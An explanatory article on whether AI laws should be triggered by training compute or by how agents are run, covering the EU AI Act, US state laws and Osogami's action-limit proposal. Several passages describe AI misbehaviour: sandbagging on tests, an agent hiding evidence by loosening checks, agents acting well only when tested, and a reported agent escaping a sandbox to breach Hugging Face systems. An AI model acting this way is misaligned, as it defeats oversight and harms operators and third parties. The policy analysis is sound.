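# Regulating AI by how it is run: persistence and autonomy as legal triggers instead of model capability

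## What sets off a legal duty, and what it means to run an AI system

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cover only some AI systems, so each law needs a test for which ones. The best-known test is the amount of computation used to train a model, the trained program at the core of an AI product. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Others argue that the test should be how people run a system: whether it works around the clock, takes on long tasks, moves physical things or uses tools without supervision. Two systems built on the same model could then be subject to different duties.

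A legal duty's *trigger* is the fact about a system, company or use that makes the duty apply. A *capability-based trigger* depends on what a model can do, which regulators estimate from training computation or test results. An *operation-based trigger* depends on how a system is run, regardless of which model it uses.

A trigger determines only who must comply. What they must do is a separate choice, which could be anything from filling in a form to halting a product. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that favours computation thresholds, proposes using a threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, and treats the content of that scrutiny as a separate matter. People can therefore agree entirely about the duties and still disagree about the trigger. Nor is an objection that some duty is too heavy an argument against the trigger, since a legislature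 could keep the trigger and lighten the duty.

### Triggers as proxies for risk

Officials can seldom observe danger before it does harm, so they instead attach legal duties to something visible that tends to go with it. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *Regulation by generalization* (2007), suggest that perhaps most regulatory law works this way. For example, the law forbids driving through a red light even at an empty junction, although its purpose is to prevent unsafe driving. It also bars 15-year-olds from driving, including those who are more responsible than a typical 20-year-old.

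Any such proxy catches some harmless cases (false alarms) and lets some dangerous ones through (misses). Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that the right rule best balances how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does. They also calculate how much a proxy adds to the ordinary risk of error. Suppose that 99% of people who do a forbidden thing are doing something wrong, and that a court is 99% sure the defendant did it. The chance that the defendant did nothing wrong is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or almost 2%, against 1% for a law aimed directly at the wrong. But a proxy that is easy to check reduces mistakes about whether the forbidden thing happened. A good trigger therefore has to track the danger closely and be easy to establish, and the fact that best meets one of these requirements may meet the other poorly.

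Vehicle weight is an everyday example of both mistakes. In Britain, goods vehicles with a permitted mass above 3.5 tonnes have long faced stricter rules than lighter vans. That single threshold triggers several separate duties: a first roadworthiness test after one year instead of three, a normal limit of nine hours' driving a day, a 45-minute break after four and a half hours' driving, and a tachograph, which records driving time.

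The false alarm came with electric vans. Their batteries push many of them over 3.5 tonnes, but the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Goods Vehicles (Testing, Drivers' Hours and Tachographs etc.)* (2026) explains that they often carry the same loads and do the same jobs as the diesel vans they replace. On 1 June 2026, the government took zero-emission goods vehicles of up to 4.25 tonnes out of the heavy-vehicle rules, according to the *Approved tachograph centre special notice 02-26* (2026). The change reduced the set of vehicles covered and left the duties themselves as they were. The safety evidence was thin in both directions. Some people who answered the government's consultation worried about road safety but gave no clear evidence of the size of the problem, while some operators said their heavier electric vans crash no more often than others. The Department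 for Transport plans to monitor collision rates.

The EU's driving-time rules did not cover vans just under 3.5 tonnes, which hauliers in Europe increasingly used to carry goods across borders. The European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles* calls this a "long-standing regulatory gap". Since 1 July 2026 the rules have covered vans above 2.5 tonnes, but only on international journeys or when a foreign haulier carries goods within another country. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020), which made the change, also exempts vans in this weight range that carry a company's own goods, provided that driving is not the driver's main job. The new trigger therefore depends on both the van's weight and how someone runs it. For example, a French haulier's three-tonne van is covered on a paid trip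 from Lyon to Turin but not on one from Lyon to Marseille.

### An AI agent at work

The argument for operation-based triggers is mostly about *AI agents*. As a working definition, an agent is a model placed in a loop in which it chooses actions, carries them out with tools and reacts to the results. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A statute that used the word "agent" without defining it would be unclear for the same reason.

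*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts: the model, which plans; the "harness", which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back; and the "scaffold", which supplies tools, memory and other services. Many people use *scaffold* for all the software around the model, and that broader sense is enough for legal purposes.

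Suppose that a ten-person firm selling kitchen equipment has an agent to manage its email and payments. An invoice for £1,840 comes in.

1. The scaffold passes the text of the email to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model replies with a request, written as text, to look up the matching order in the accounting software.
3. The scaffold runs the search and hands the result back.
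4. The order matches, so the model requests a payment of £1,840 to the supplier.
5. The scaffold stops at an approval checkpoint and shows the request to the owner, who accepts or refuses it.
6. The owner accepts, the payment goes out, and the scaffold saves a note in the agent's memory that the firm has paid this invoice. The loop then starts again with the next email.

The model here produces only text. No money moves until the scaffold turns that text into a bank instruction, so the firm can change what the agent can do by changing the scaffold. An agent's *action space* is the set of tools, systems and physical controls within its reach. Reid and colleagues point out that memory and planning modules in the scaffold can also draw stronger performance out of the same model, so a test of the bare model may understate what the finished agent can do.

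Similar products are on sale. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, launched in 2026, connects Claude models to accounting, payment and office software, and Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin* lists email among the connected tools. The owner can approve the work before Claude sends or pays anything, or let a job run from start to finish.

### The four operating conditions

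Four facts about how a system runs often come up as possible legal triggers. The table defines each one and gives two examples from the kitchen-equipment firm, one without it and one with it.

| Condition | Meaning | Off | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Continued operation across hours, days or sessions, with stored memory and no new human request | The agent starts when the owner opens it and keeps no memory afterwards | The agent checks the inbox day and night and keeps a record of last month's disputes |
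| Long tasks | Pursuit of one goal that would take a skilled person hours or days | "Draft a reply to this customer" | "Close the accounts for the quarter" |
| Physical actuation | Control of machines that move or change things in the physical world | The agent handles only messages and money | The agent also unlocks the warehouse and runs the forklift |
| Unsupervised tool access | Use of tools without a person approving or directing the steps | The owner confirms every payment | Payments go out without the owner |

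The firm could move from the third column to the fourth, row by row, with the same model throughout.

The rows are also independent of one another. An agent that sorts each new email as it arrives is persistent but never does a long task, while one that closes the quarter's accounts in one afternoon and then shuts down does a long task without being persistent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish agency, which depends on the tools an agent has, from autonomy, the extent to which it acts without a person involved. In their example, an agent that runs continuously in the background with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator, has a great deal of autonomy and hardly any agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that an extra tool matters only if it lets the system bring about something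 it couldn't before. If the firm's agent can already pay anyone, a second payment service changes very little, but access to the customer database might change a lot.

Feng and colleagues illustrate how an agent's autonomy can vary while its model stays fixed. They describe an agent with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), and change only the user's role. As an "operator", the user plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms. As a "collaborator", the user splits the work with the agent, and as a "consultant", the user comments while the agent plans and carries out the job. The last two roles are "approver" and "observer". These examples are hypothetical, but usage data support the same point. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks its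 user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that something besides capability contributed. However, the product's user base was also growing quickly, and nearly all of the work was programming.

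The claim that a firm can freely switch each condition on or off needs two qualifications. The first is that the long-task condition is more closely tied to capability than the other three, because a firm can give any model a week's work but a weak model will fail at it. The usual measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the software runs. In early 2026 the evaluation group METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while only about one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes.

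The model's own behavior also affects how much supervision takes place. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex jobs as on the simplest, and Anthropic concludes that autonomy emerges from the model, the user and the product together. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice for the agent's designers. The difference matters less than it seems for a legal trigger, because on either account the model alone does not determine how autonomous a system is.

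"Unsupervised" is the hardest of the four terms to define. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) defines full autonomy as making decisions and putting them into effect without human approval, and warns that people who do approve may end up rubber-stamping whatever the AI suggests. If an owner clicks "yes" two hundred times a day, the AI is not fully autonomous under this definition, even though the owner barely supervises it. In the Claude Code figures, experienced users approved fewer actions in advance than new users did, but they interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them were evidently watching. A legal trigger based only on prior approval would therefore apply to a programmer who watches the agent closely but not to an owner who approves everything without checking.

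### Who trains a model and who runs it

The two kinds of trigger also concern different stages of a model's life. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Most estimates count only the main training run, though the EU's AI Act also counts later refinement and the generation of artificial training data. *Inference compute* is the computation used each time someone runs the trained model. One request uses very little compute compared with training, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the total across all requests to a popular system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

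The firm's agent uses inference compute to read 300 emails a day, but this does not change the model's training compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in training therefore treats a model the same way whether it drafts one letter a week or runs a company's payments overnight. Inference compute is partly a matter of capability, however, because a user can often get better results from the same model by using more of it, for example by asking the same question many times and keeping the best reply.

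Usually one organisation, the *developer*, trains the model, and another, the *deployer*, puts a system built on it to use. The kitchen-equipment firm is a deployer, and a software company that built the scaffold may stand between it and the developer. Anthropic has no reliable way to link the separate requests it receives from a customer's own agent into one session of work, and it cannot see whether a person later reviews the results. The firm knows who approves its payments, but it may have no way to learn the model's training compute, which many developers keep private. The choice of trigger therefore affects who can tell that a duty has begun.

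People disagree about which fact should make legal duties apply to advanced AI. Supporters of capability-based triggers say it should be what the model can do, because a dangerous ability is present wherever the model is used. Supporters of operation-based triggers say it should be how the system runs, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Duties could instead depend on the use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, whatever the technology. They could also depend on the company, on the ground that large developers are few and easy to find, or on a single action, such as a payment above a certain sum. The last option is to combine several facts, as the European van rule combines mass with paid work across a border.

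## The case for triggers based on model capability

Supporters of capability-based triggers worry mainly about large-scale harm, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or automates hacking. Anyone with access to a capable enough model could get that help, so supporters want legal duties to begin with the company that trains it. A trigger that applies this early has to rely on a proxy for capability, and Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the most suitable one now available.

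The argument linking training compute to risk has three steps. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to be better at practical tasks. Greater ability then raises the risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and because they rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. Each step is only approximate. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, on the Institute for Law and AI's website, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored almost nothing on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

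Supporters of compute thresholds prefer them, despite their drawbacks, for practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a duty to protect the model from theft can apply during training. A developer could deliberately lower a model's test score without reducing its ability, but cutting training compute generally makes the model worse. Cloud companies can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and university laboratories. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, using an optimistic assumption about rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

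A duty on the developer also covers a model regardless of its later use. The same model may sort invoices for one customer and write attack software for another, and a requirement to test and secure it before release applies in both cases. An operation-based duty would begin only when somebody switched a system on, and a person planning an attack would ignore it. This argument matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall it after release.

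Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds only for duties aimed at large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. In their view, rules against discrimination in hiring should depend on how a system is used, and copyright and privacy rules should apply to every general-purpose model.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers, the model's parameters (N) and the tokens of training data (D). Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces into which software splits text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it:

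Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ that American states use. The model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but would fall outside the frontier laws of California and New York. The example is close to a real case, since *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, among those at or above 10²⁵.

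An outsider could check the figure from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week. At that rate, the model above would need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or about 3,700 chips running for a year. It would need more in practice because chips seldom run at full speed. Work on that scale shows up in rental bills and electricity use.

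*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on training compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud billing records could provide a check now, but they don't cover companies that own their chips, and they don't add up work split among several providers. Software that recognises AI training from signals such as power and network use has reached 95% accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise the work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Training compute is therefore hard to hide from a single cloud provider, but a company with its own data centre could misreport it more easily.

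### The laws now in place

The first legal threshold of this kind came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU and three American states have put thresholds into statutes.

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) puts it. A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.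 The developer may try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users, its autonomy and its access to tools.

These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments to the Act in July 2026 kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review, but postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The part of the Act that depends on capability therefore became enforceable before much of the part that depends on use.

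California, New York and Illinois use almost the same trigger. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Whoever trains one must publish a short transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's penalty clause names only these large developers.

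| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days; safety framework for large developers | $1 million per violation |
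| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Same | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Same | Similar to the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California deadline comes from the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, and the penalty comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first to require outside audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on the same day as Illinois's and that California's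 has applied since January 2026.

The 2025 version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amendments of March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. A revenue test helps because computing gets cheaper each year, so a compute threshold alone would gradually reach smaller firms. But it also means a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties.

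All three state laws place their duties on developers. The kitchen-equipment firm whose agent pays its invoices has not trained a model, so it has no duties under these laws, however it runs the agent. A federal law might eventually displace the state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that President Trump's policy framework calls for this. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House proposal, uses the same $500 million test, so the trigger might remain under federal law.

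### Test results as triggers

The other form of capability-based trigger depends on how a model performs in tests. Evaluators may score it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, or use red-teaming, in which experts probe it for dangerous abilities. Both methods assess ability directly instead of inferring it from the size of the training run.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already follow such triggers voluntarily, under safety frameworks that set the protections a model needs once it reaches a given level of ability. The state laws make such frameworks mandatory. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its framework must also describe the protections that apply once a model reaches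 those thresholds. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty.

A test result can therefore trigger a legal duty in New York, but the company chooses the test and the threshold. It may also change them if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Test results depend on how hard the testers try. A model might fail a hacking exercise when an evaluator asks it once, then succeed when another evaluator gives it a search tool, some worked examples and a hundred attempts. The first failure was therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, and they recommend that testers apply such improvements when testing for a model's full abilities.

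A legal trigger makes the problem worse by giving developers that want to avoid the duty a reason to test half-heartedly. They could choose favourable tests or train the model to score badly. The model might also underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. Even honest evaluators can disagree, because small changes in a question's wording can change the score and several competing benchmarks cover the same skill. A model also can't be tested until it exists, so a company planning a training run cannot be sure which rules will apply to the result.

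Heim and Koessler, like the Institute for Law and AI article, conclude from this comparison that compute should come first, because it is easy to measure and available early, and that tests should then determine which protections a model needs.

### Four ways to stay below a threshold

A developer can sometimes get a more capable system without the training compute that the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, support thresholds and describe four methods that could undermine them. They caution that their estimates of how much compute these methods save come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

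Heavy fine-tuning is the simplest way around a compute threshold. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then add a second round of training that the law does not count. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that extra training equal to about 14.4% of the original compute produces a detectable general improvement, and they propose counting fine-tuning above 15%. Current laws already count fine-tuning, and those in the three states set no minimum. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against counting it, arguing that fine-tuning used little compute and that many small firms did it.

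Reusing an existing model is harder to deal with. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns from examples produced by a large "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the student can need up to ten times less compute than a comparable model trained from scratch. They suggest either covering every student of a covered teacher or lowering the threshold tenfold for students. New York's original Act covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision. A company that trains a teacher with more than 10²⁶ operations still becomes a frontier developer in New York, even if it never releases the teacher, but the smaller student it sells would probably not count as a frontier model.

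With model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a smaller trained model and continues training, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. The EU's cumulative count would probably include both stages. But an expanded model could still perform like one above the 10²⁵ threshold while its total stays below it, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ for expanded models.

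The last method moves computation from training to use. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase.

Take a model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the EU threshold. By their estimate, its usual inference compute is about 10¹¹ FLOP. A user raises that to 10¹⁴, a thousandfold increase, perhaps by generating many answers and keeping the best. On their ratio, the system now performs like one with 100 times the training compute:

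10²⁴ × 100 = 10²⁶ FLOP

That is ten times the EU threshold, but the law still counts only 10²⁴. The exact ratio varies by task, and outside mathematics and programming the gains usually level off after this point. The cost also recurs with every request, so the method would be expensive for a popular chatbot. It would better suit someone with a few valuable tasks, who could be an attacker.

Pistillo and Villalobos would add this extra inference compute to the training total. But the person running the model decides how much to use, often long after training ends. Their proposal would make a capability-based trigger depend partly on how the model is run, so regulators would need to know how individual users run their systems.

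### The reply that a threshold is a first filter

Sara Hooker objected to compute thresholds altogether in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questioning whether training compute is a good guide to risk and warning that thresholds could soon become obsolete. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Hooker writes that many improvements in performance are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they don't add to training compute.

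Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that Hooker's critique lacks nuance about what a threshold should do. They would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look. The EU's Digital Services Act works in a similar way, requiring risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not a particular platform has done any harm.

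The reply works well for false alarms. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and in the EU can then try to show that the presumption is wrong. The reply works less well for misses, because a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't trigger the closer look. The EU can designate such a model individually, but the definition in the New York Act has no similar route, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside it however badly it does in safety tests.

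*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a specialist drug-discovery model, so that it looked for the most toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws have no comparable threshold, and they would exclude a purely biological model of any size because they apply only to models with general abilities.

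### Keeping the threshold up to date

A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to greater capability as training methods improve. According to one estimate in the Institute for Law and AI article, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years, or four doublings, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU threshold.

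This seems to be a reason to lower the threshold, though Heim and Koessler conclude that the right direction is uncertain. Lowering it would bring in many more developers, including small ones, and evaluations might meanwhile show that models at the old level are fairly safe. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which would free the 405-billion-parameter model from the presumption. The Commission has the power to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, even though experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

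In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado argues for keeping capability as the trigger but dropping fixed compute thresholds. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration chose it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado argues that a law meant for a handful of systems would then burden many harmless ones, while distilled models and "reasoning" models, which do much of their computing when they answer, could escape it. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update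 it regularly. Other laws would continue to deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, since those harms depend on how people use a system.

This proposal would track danger more closely than a fixed number, but it would bring back the difficulties of testing. It would also need to define "frontier" as relative or absolute. Maldonado approves of the EU's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. Under a purely relative test, a model stops being covered once enough better models appear, even though its abilities, including any ability to help someone make a weapon, have not changed. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need further legislation.

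## The case for triggers based on how a system is run

Supporters of operation-based triggers point out that a model far behind the frontier can still empty a company's bank account if somebody gives it the login. An agent does harm through the tools it can reach, and the people who set it up choose those tools, regardless of the model's training compute or test scores.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives an example from scientific computing. An agent is asked to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that revealed the problem. Either change would complete the task but hide evidence the scientists need. The damage depends on whether the agent can submit the altered job itself or has to leave it in a queue for review. DeBardeleben concludes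 that a weaker model confined to such a queue may be safer than a stronger one with direct access and sparse logs.

That comparison changes both the model and its access, so it cannot separate their effects. A better test gives the weaker model more access. Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm lets a cheap, error-prone model pay anyone without approval, and lets a far better model only read last month's invoices. The weak model is then more likely to lose the firm money, because the strong one cannot spend any.

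This is true only as long as the system stays confined. In July 2026, as DeBardeleben recounts, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over several days without anyone directing each one. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking and had reduced its tendency to refuse, so how people ran it mattered a good deal, but a weaker model would probably not have found the way out.

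### Osogami's objection to counting computation

The most detailed proposal for an operation-based trigger is Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Safety tests offer limited protection against these because a real-world test could itself cause the disaster, while an agent in an artificial test might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until its release.

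Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of most existing language models, which share a basic design and differ mainly in size and data. But agents can gain further ability after training by searching through many possible sequences of steps and keeping the promising ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that progress is harder for regulators to track when it doesn't come from larger training runs. When those runs were the main source of progress, regulators could find the leading companies by following scarce chips and energy.

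An obvious repair is to count inference compute as well, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. Osogami gives four reasons why that would not be enough for advanced agents:

1. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. The gain varies with the search method, the difficulty of the task and the model.
2. Many people can run the same agent separately. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a harmful shortcut, a thousand independent runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, even though no single run uses much computation.
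3. A run has no clear beginning or end. An agent may store its results for later, and a different agent may pick them up without knowing how much computation went into them.
4. An agent that keeps learning can make expensive reasoning cheap. It might find a good sequence of steps through a long search, then retrain its model to produce the whole sequence at once.

Measuring models by number of operations is also a problem, because developers design some models specifically to reason with little computation. Two models that use the same number of operations can therefore differ greatly in ability.

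### Why Osogami counts actions

Research on safe agents usually asks whether an action is safe in the state of the world where the agent takes it. Deleting a file, for instance, is harmless if a backup exists. The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, *s*, and the action, *a*:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

To use this model for safety, somebody has to know the state. Researchers can know it in small simulated grids, but in the real world an agent sees only a fragment of its surroundings, and nobody can list the features that would warn of an extinction-level catastrophe.

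Actions are easier to observe than states, because the people who build an agent choose its tools and its software can record each use. As a practical compromise, Osogami therefore leaves the state out and asks whether a sequence of actions is safe from any starting state that would normally occur without the agent. Osogami concedes that this seems overly strict, and replies that the starting state may matter little after enough steps, but admits that the mathematical property behind this reply rarely holds in real environments.

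The rule uses two grades of safety. A sequence is *acceptable* if it carries low existential risk and *strongly acceptable* if it carries very low existential risk. In its simplest form, the rule is:

If all sequences of length T − 1 are strongly acceptable, then all sequences of length T are acceptable.

Regulators can let an agent take up to T actions in a row without human involvement. If runs of length T cause no trouble for long enough, regulators can move them into the safer grade and raise the limit to T + 1.

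The rule depends on the assumption that risk changes gradually. Let g(z) be the unknown risk score of a sequence z, with any score of zero or less counting as acceptable, and let d be a measure of the distance between two sequences. Osogami assumes that two scores never differ by more than the distance between their sequences, a condition that mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. If a known sequence z₀ has a score of −ε or lower, then for any z within a distance of ε:

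g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z₀, z) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

So z is acceptable too. A regulator has to decide which sequences to treat as known to be safe, how to measure distance, and how large a step (ε) to allow. If all sequences of up to 1,000 actions are strongly acceptable, distance is the difference in length, and the step is one, the next limit is 1,001 actions.

A compute threshold can have the same form. If models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations are strongly acceptable and regulators allow one tenfold step beyond that, then models trained with up to 10²⁵ are acceptable. This step is much larger than going from 1,000 actions to 1,001, which is an increase of 0.1%.

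To put the rule into practice, Osogami suggests that developers or deployers file three things with a regulator:

- **Action space:** the actions that the agent may take on its own.
- **Autonomy limit:** the longest sequence it may take before a person has to intervene, with an explanation of how the firm measures length.
- **Safety evidence:** test results and operating records showing that shorter sequences are safe.

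The regulator would review the filing and decide whether the firm may deploy the agent. Limits would differ between, say, an agent that writes text and one that controls machinery. The proposal thus contains two triggers. A firm would have to file if it runs an advanced agent, and it would have to involve a person when the agent reaches its limit.

### One agent, then ten sub-agents

A hard limit on actions can create a hazard by stopping an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm's agent takes four actions for each invoice: it finds the order, pays the supplier, emails a confirmation and saves a note. The regulator accepts that runs of up to 49 actions carry very low risk, so it sets the limit at 50. The agent finishes 12 invoices in 48 actions. On the thirteenth, it finds the order, pays the supplier and stops. It has not saved a note of the payment, so it might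 pay the same invoice again on its next run.

Osogami would let regulators count only actions with tangible outside effects, such as payments and messages to people. Each invoice then uses two counted actions, so under the same limit of 50, the agent can process 25 invoices before it stops, which is about twice as much work.

If a regulator raised the limit by one action at a time and each review took a month, going from 50 to 1,000 actions would take about 79 years. The regulator could instead double the limit at each review and pass 1,000 after five reviews, but it would need to be confident that risk changes little between, for example, 400 and 800 actions. Osogami wants the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, though the pace would depend heavily on how regulators measured the distance between one limit and the next.

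Suppose a lead agent closes the quarter's accounts with the help of ten sub-agents. Each sub-agent takes 40 actions, and the lead agent takes 20 to hand out the work and collect the results. No agent takes more than 50 actions, but together they take 420. Osogami would treat their work as a single *action graph*, a network in which each point is an action and the links show how one action feeds into another. A graph of size N is acceptable if all graphs of size N − 1 are strongly acceptable.

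If the limit for the whole graph were also 50, the lead agent's 20 actions would leave only three for each sub-agent. To run the team as planned, the firm would need evidence on graphs of up to 419 actions.

The lead agent can keep the tally here because it assigns all the work. Without a central controller, the agents would have to report their actions to one another. If the firm's agent also exchanges emails with a supplier's agent, the two may produce a joint result that neither company can count. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance. The size of a graph also doesn't show its shape. In a single chain of 420 actions, each can build on the last, while the same number split into ten parallel branches finish sooner and leave a person less time to notice a problem.

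### Whether small steps can hide growing risk

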